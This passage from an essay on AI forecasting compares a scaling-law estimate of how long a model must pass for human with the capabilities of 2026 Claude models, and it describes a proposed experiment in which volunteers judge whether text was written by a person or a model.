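At the middle rate, the formula predicts that such a model would pass for human over 1,400 to 2,700 tokens, well short of the target. Yet the Claude models were among the most capable of 2026, a year in which AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Kaplan's figure doesn't cover OpenAI's mathematical model, which is a separate system. Still, the Claude models' capability makes it hard to treat the threshold as the compute needed for valuable research, and it fits Barnett and Besiroglu's claim that competence can come before indistinguishability.

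The comparison does not show that next-token prediction alone produced the models' capabilities. The scaling law covers only next-token training, whereas the Claude models also learned from rewards, a kind of training meant to move a model's writing away from what people would write. The conversion is also rough, because progress in computer vision may be a poor guide to progress in language models. Kaplan considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent gains in capability, and if algorithms improved faster than sixfold a year, the shortfall could be smaller than in any row of the table.

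These models also don't test the bound itself. Refuting it would require training a model that passes for human over 10,000 tokens and finding that it still can't transform science. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would at least measure the slowdown, which is now a guess. Volunteers read a text that appears one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Running the experiment with the base model behind a 2026 system would show how closely that model imitates people. Comparing the result with the research the finished system produces could then show how much imitation its abilities had required.
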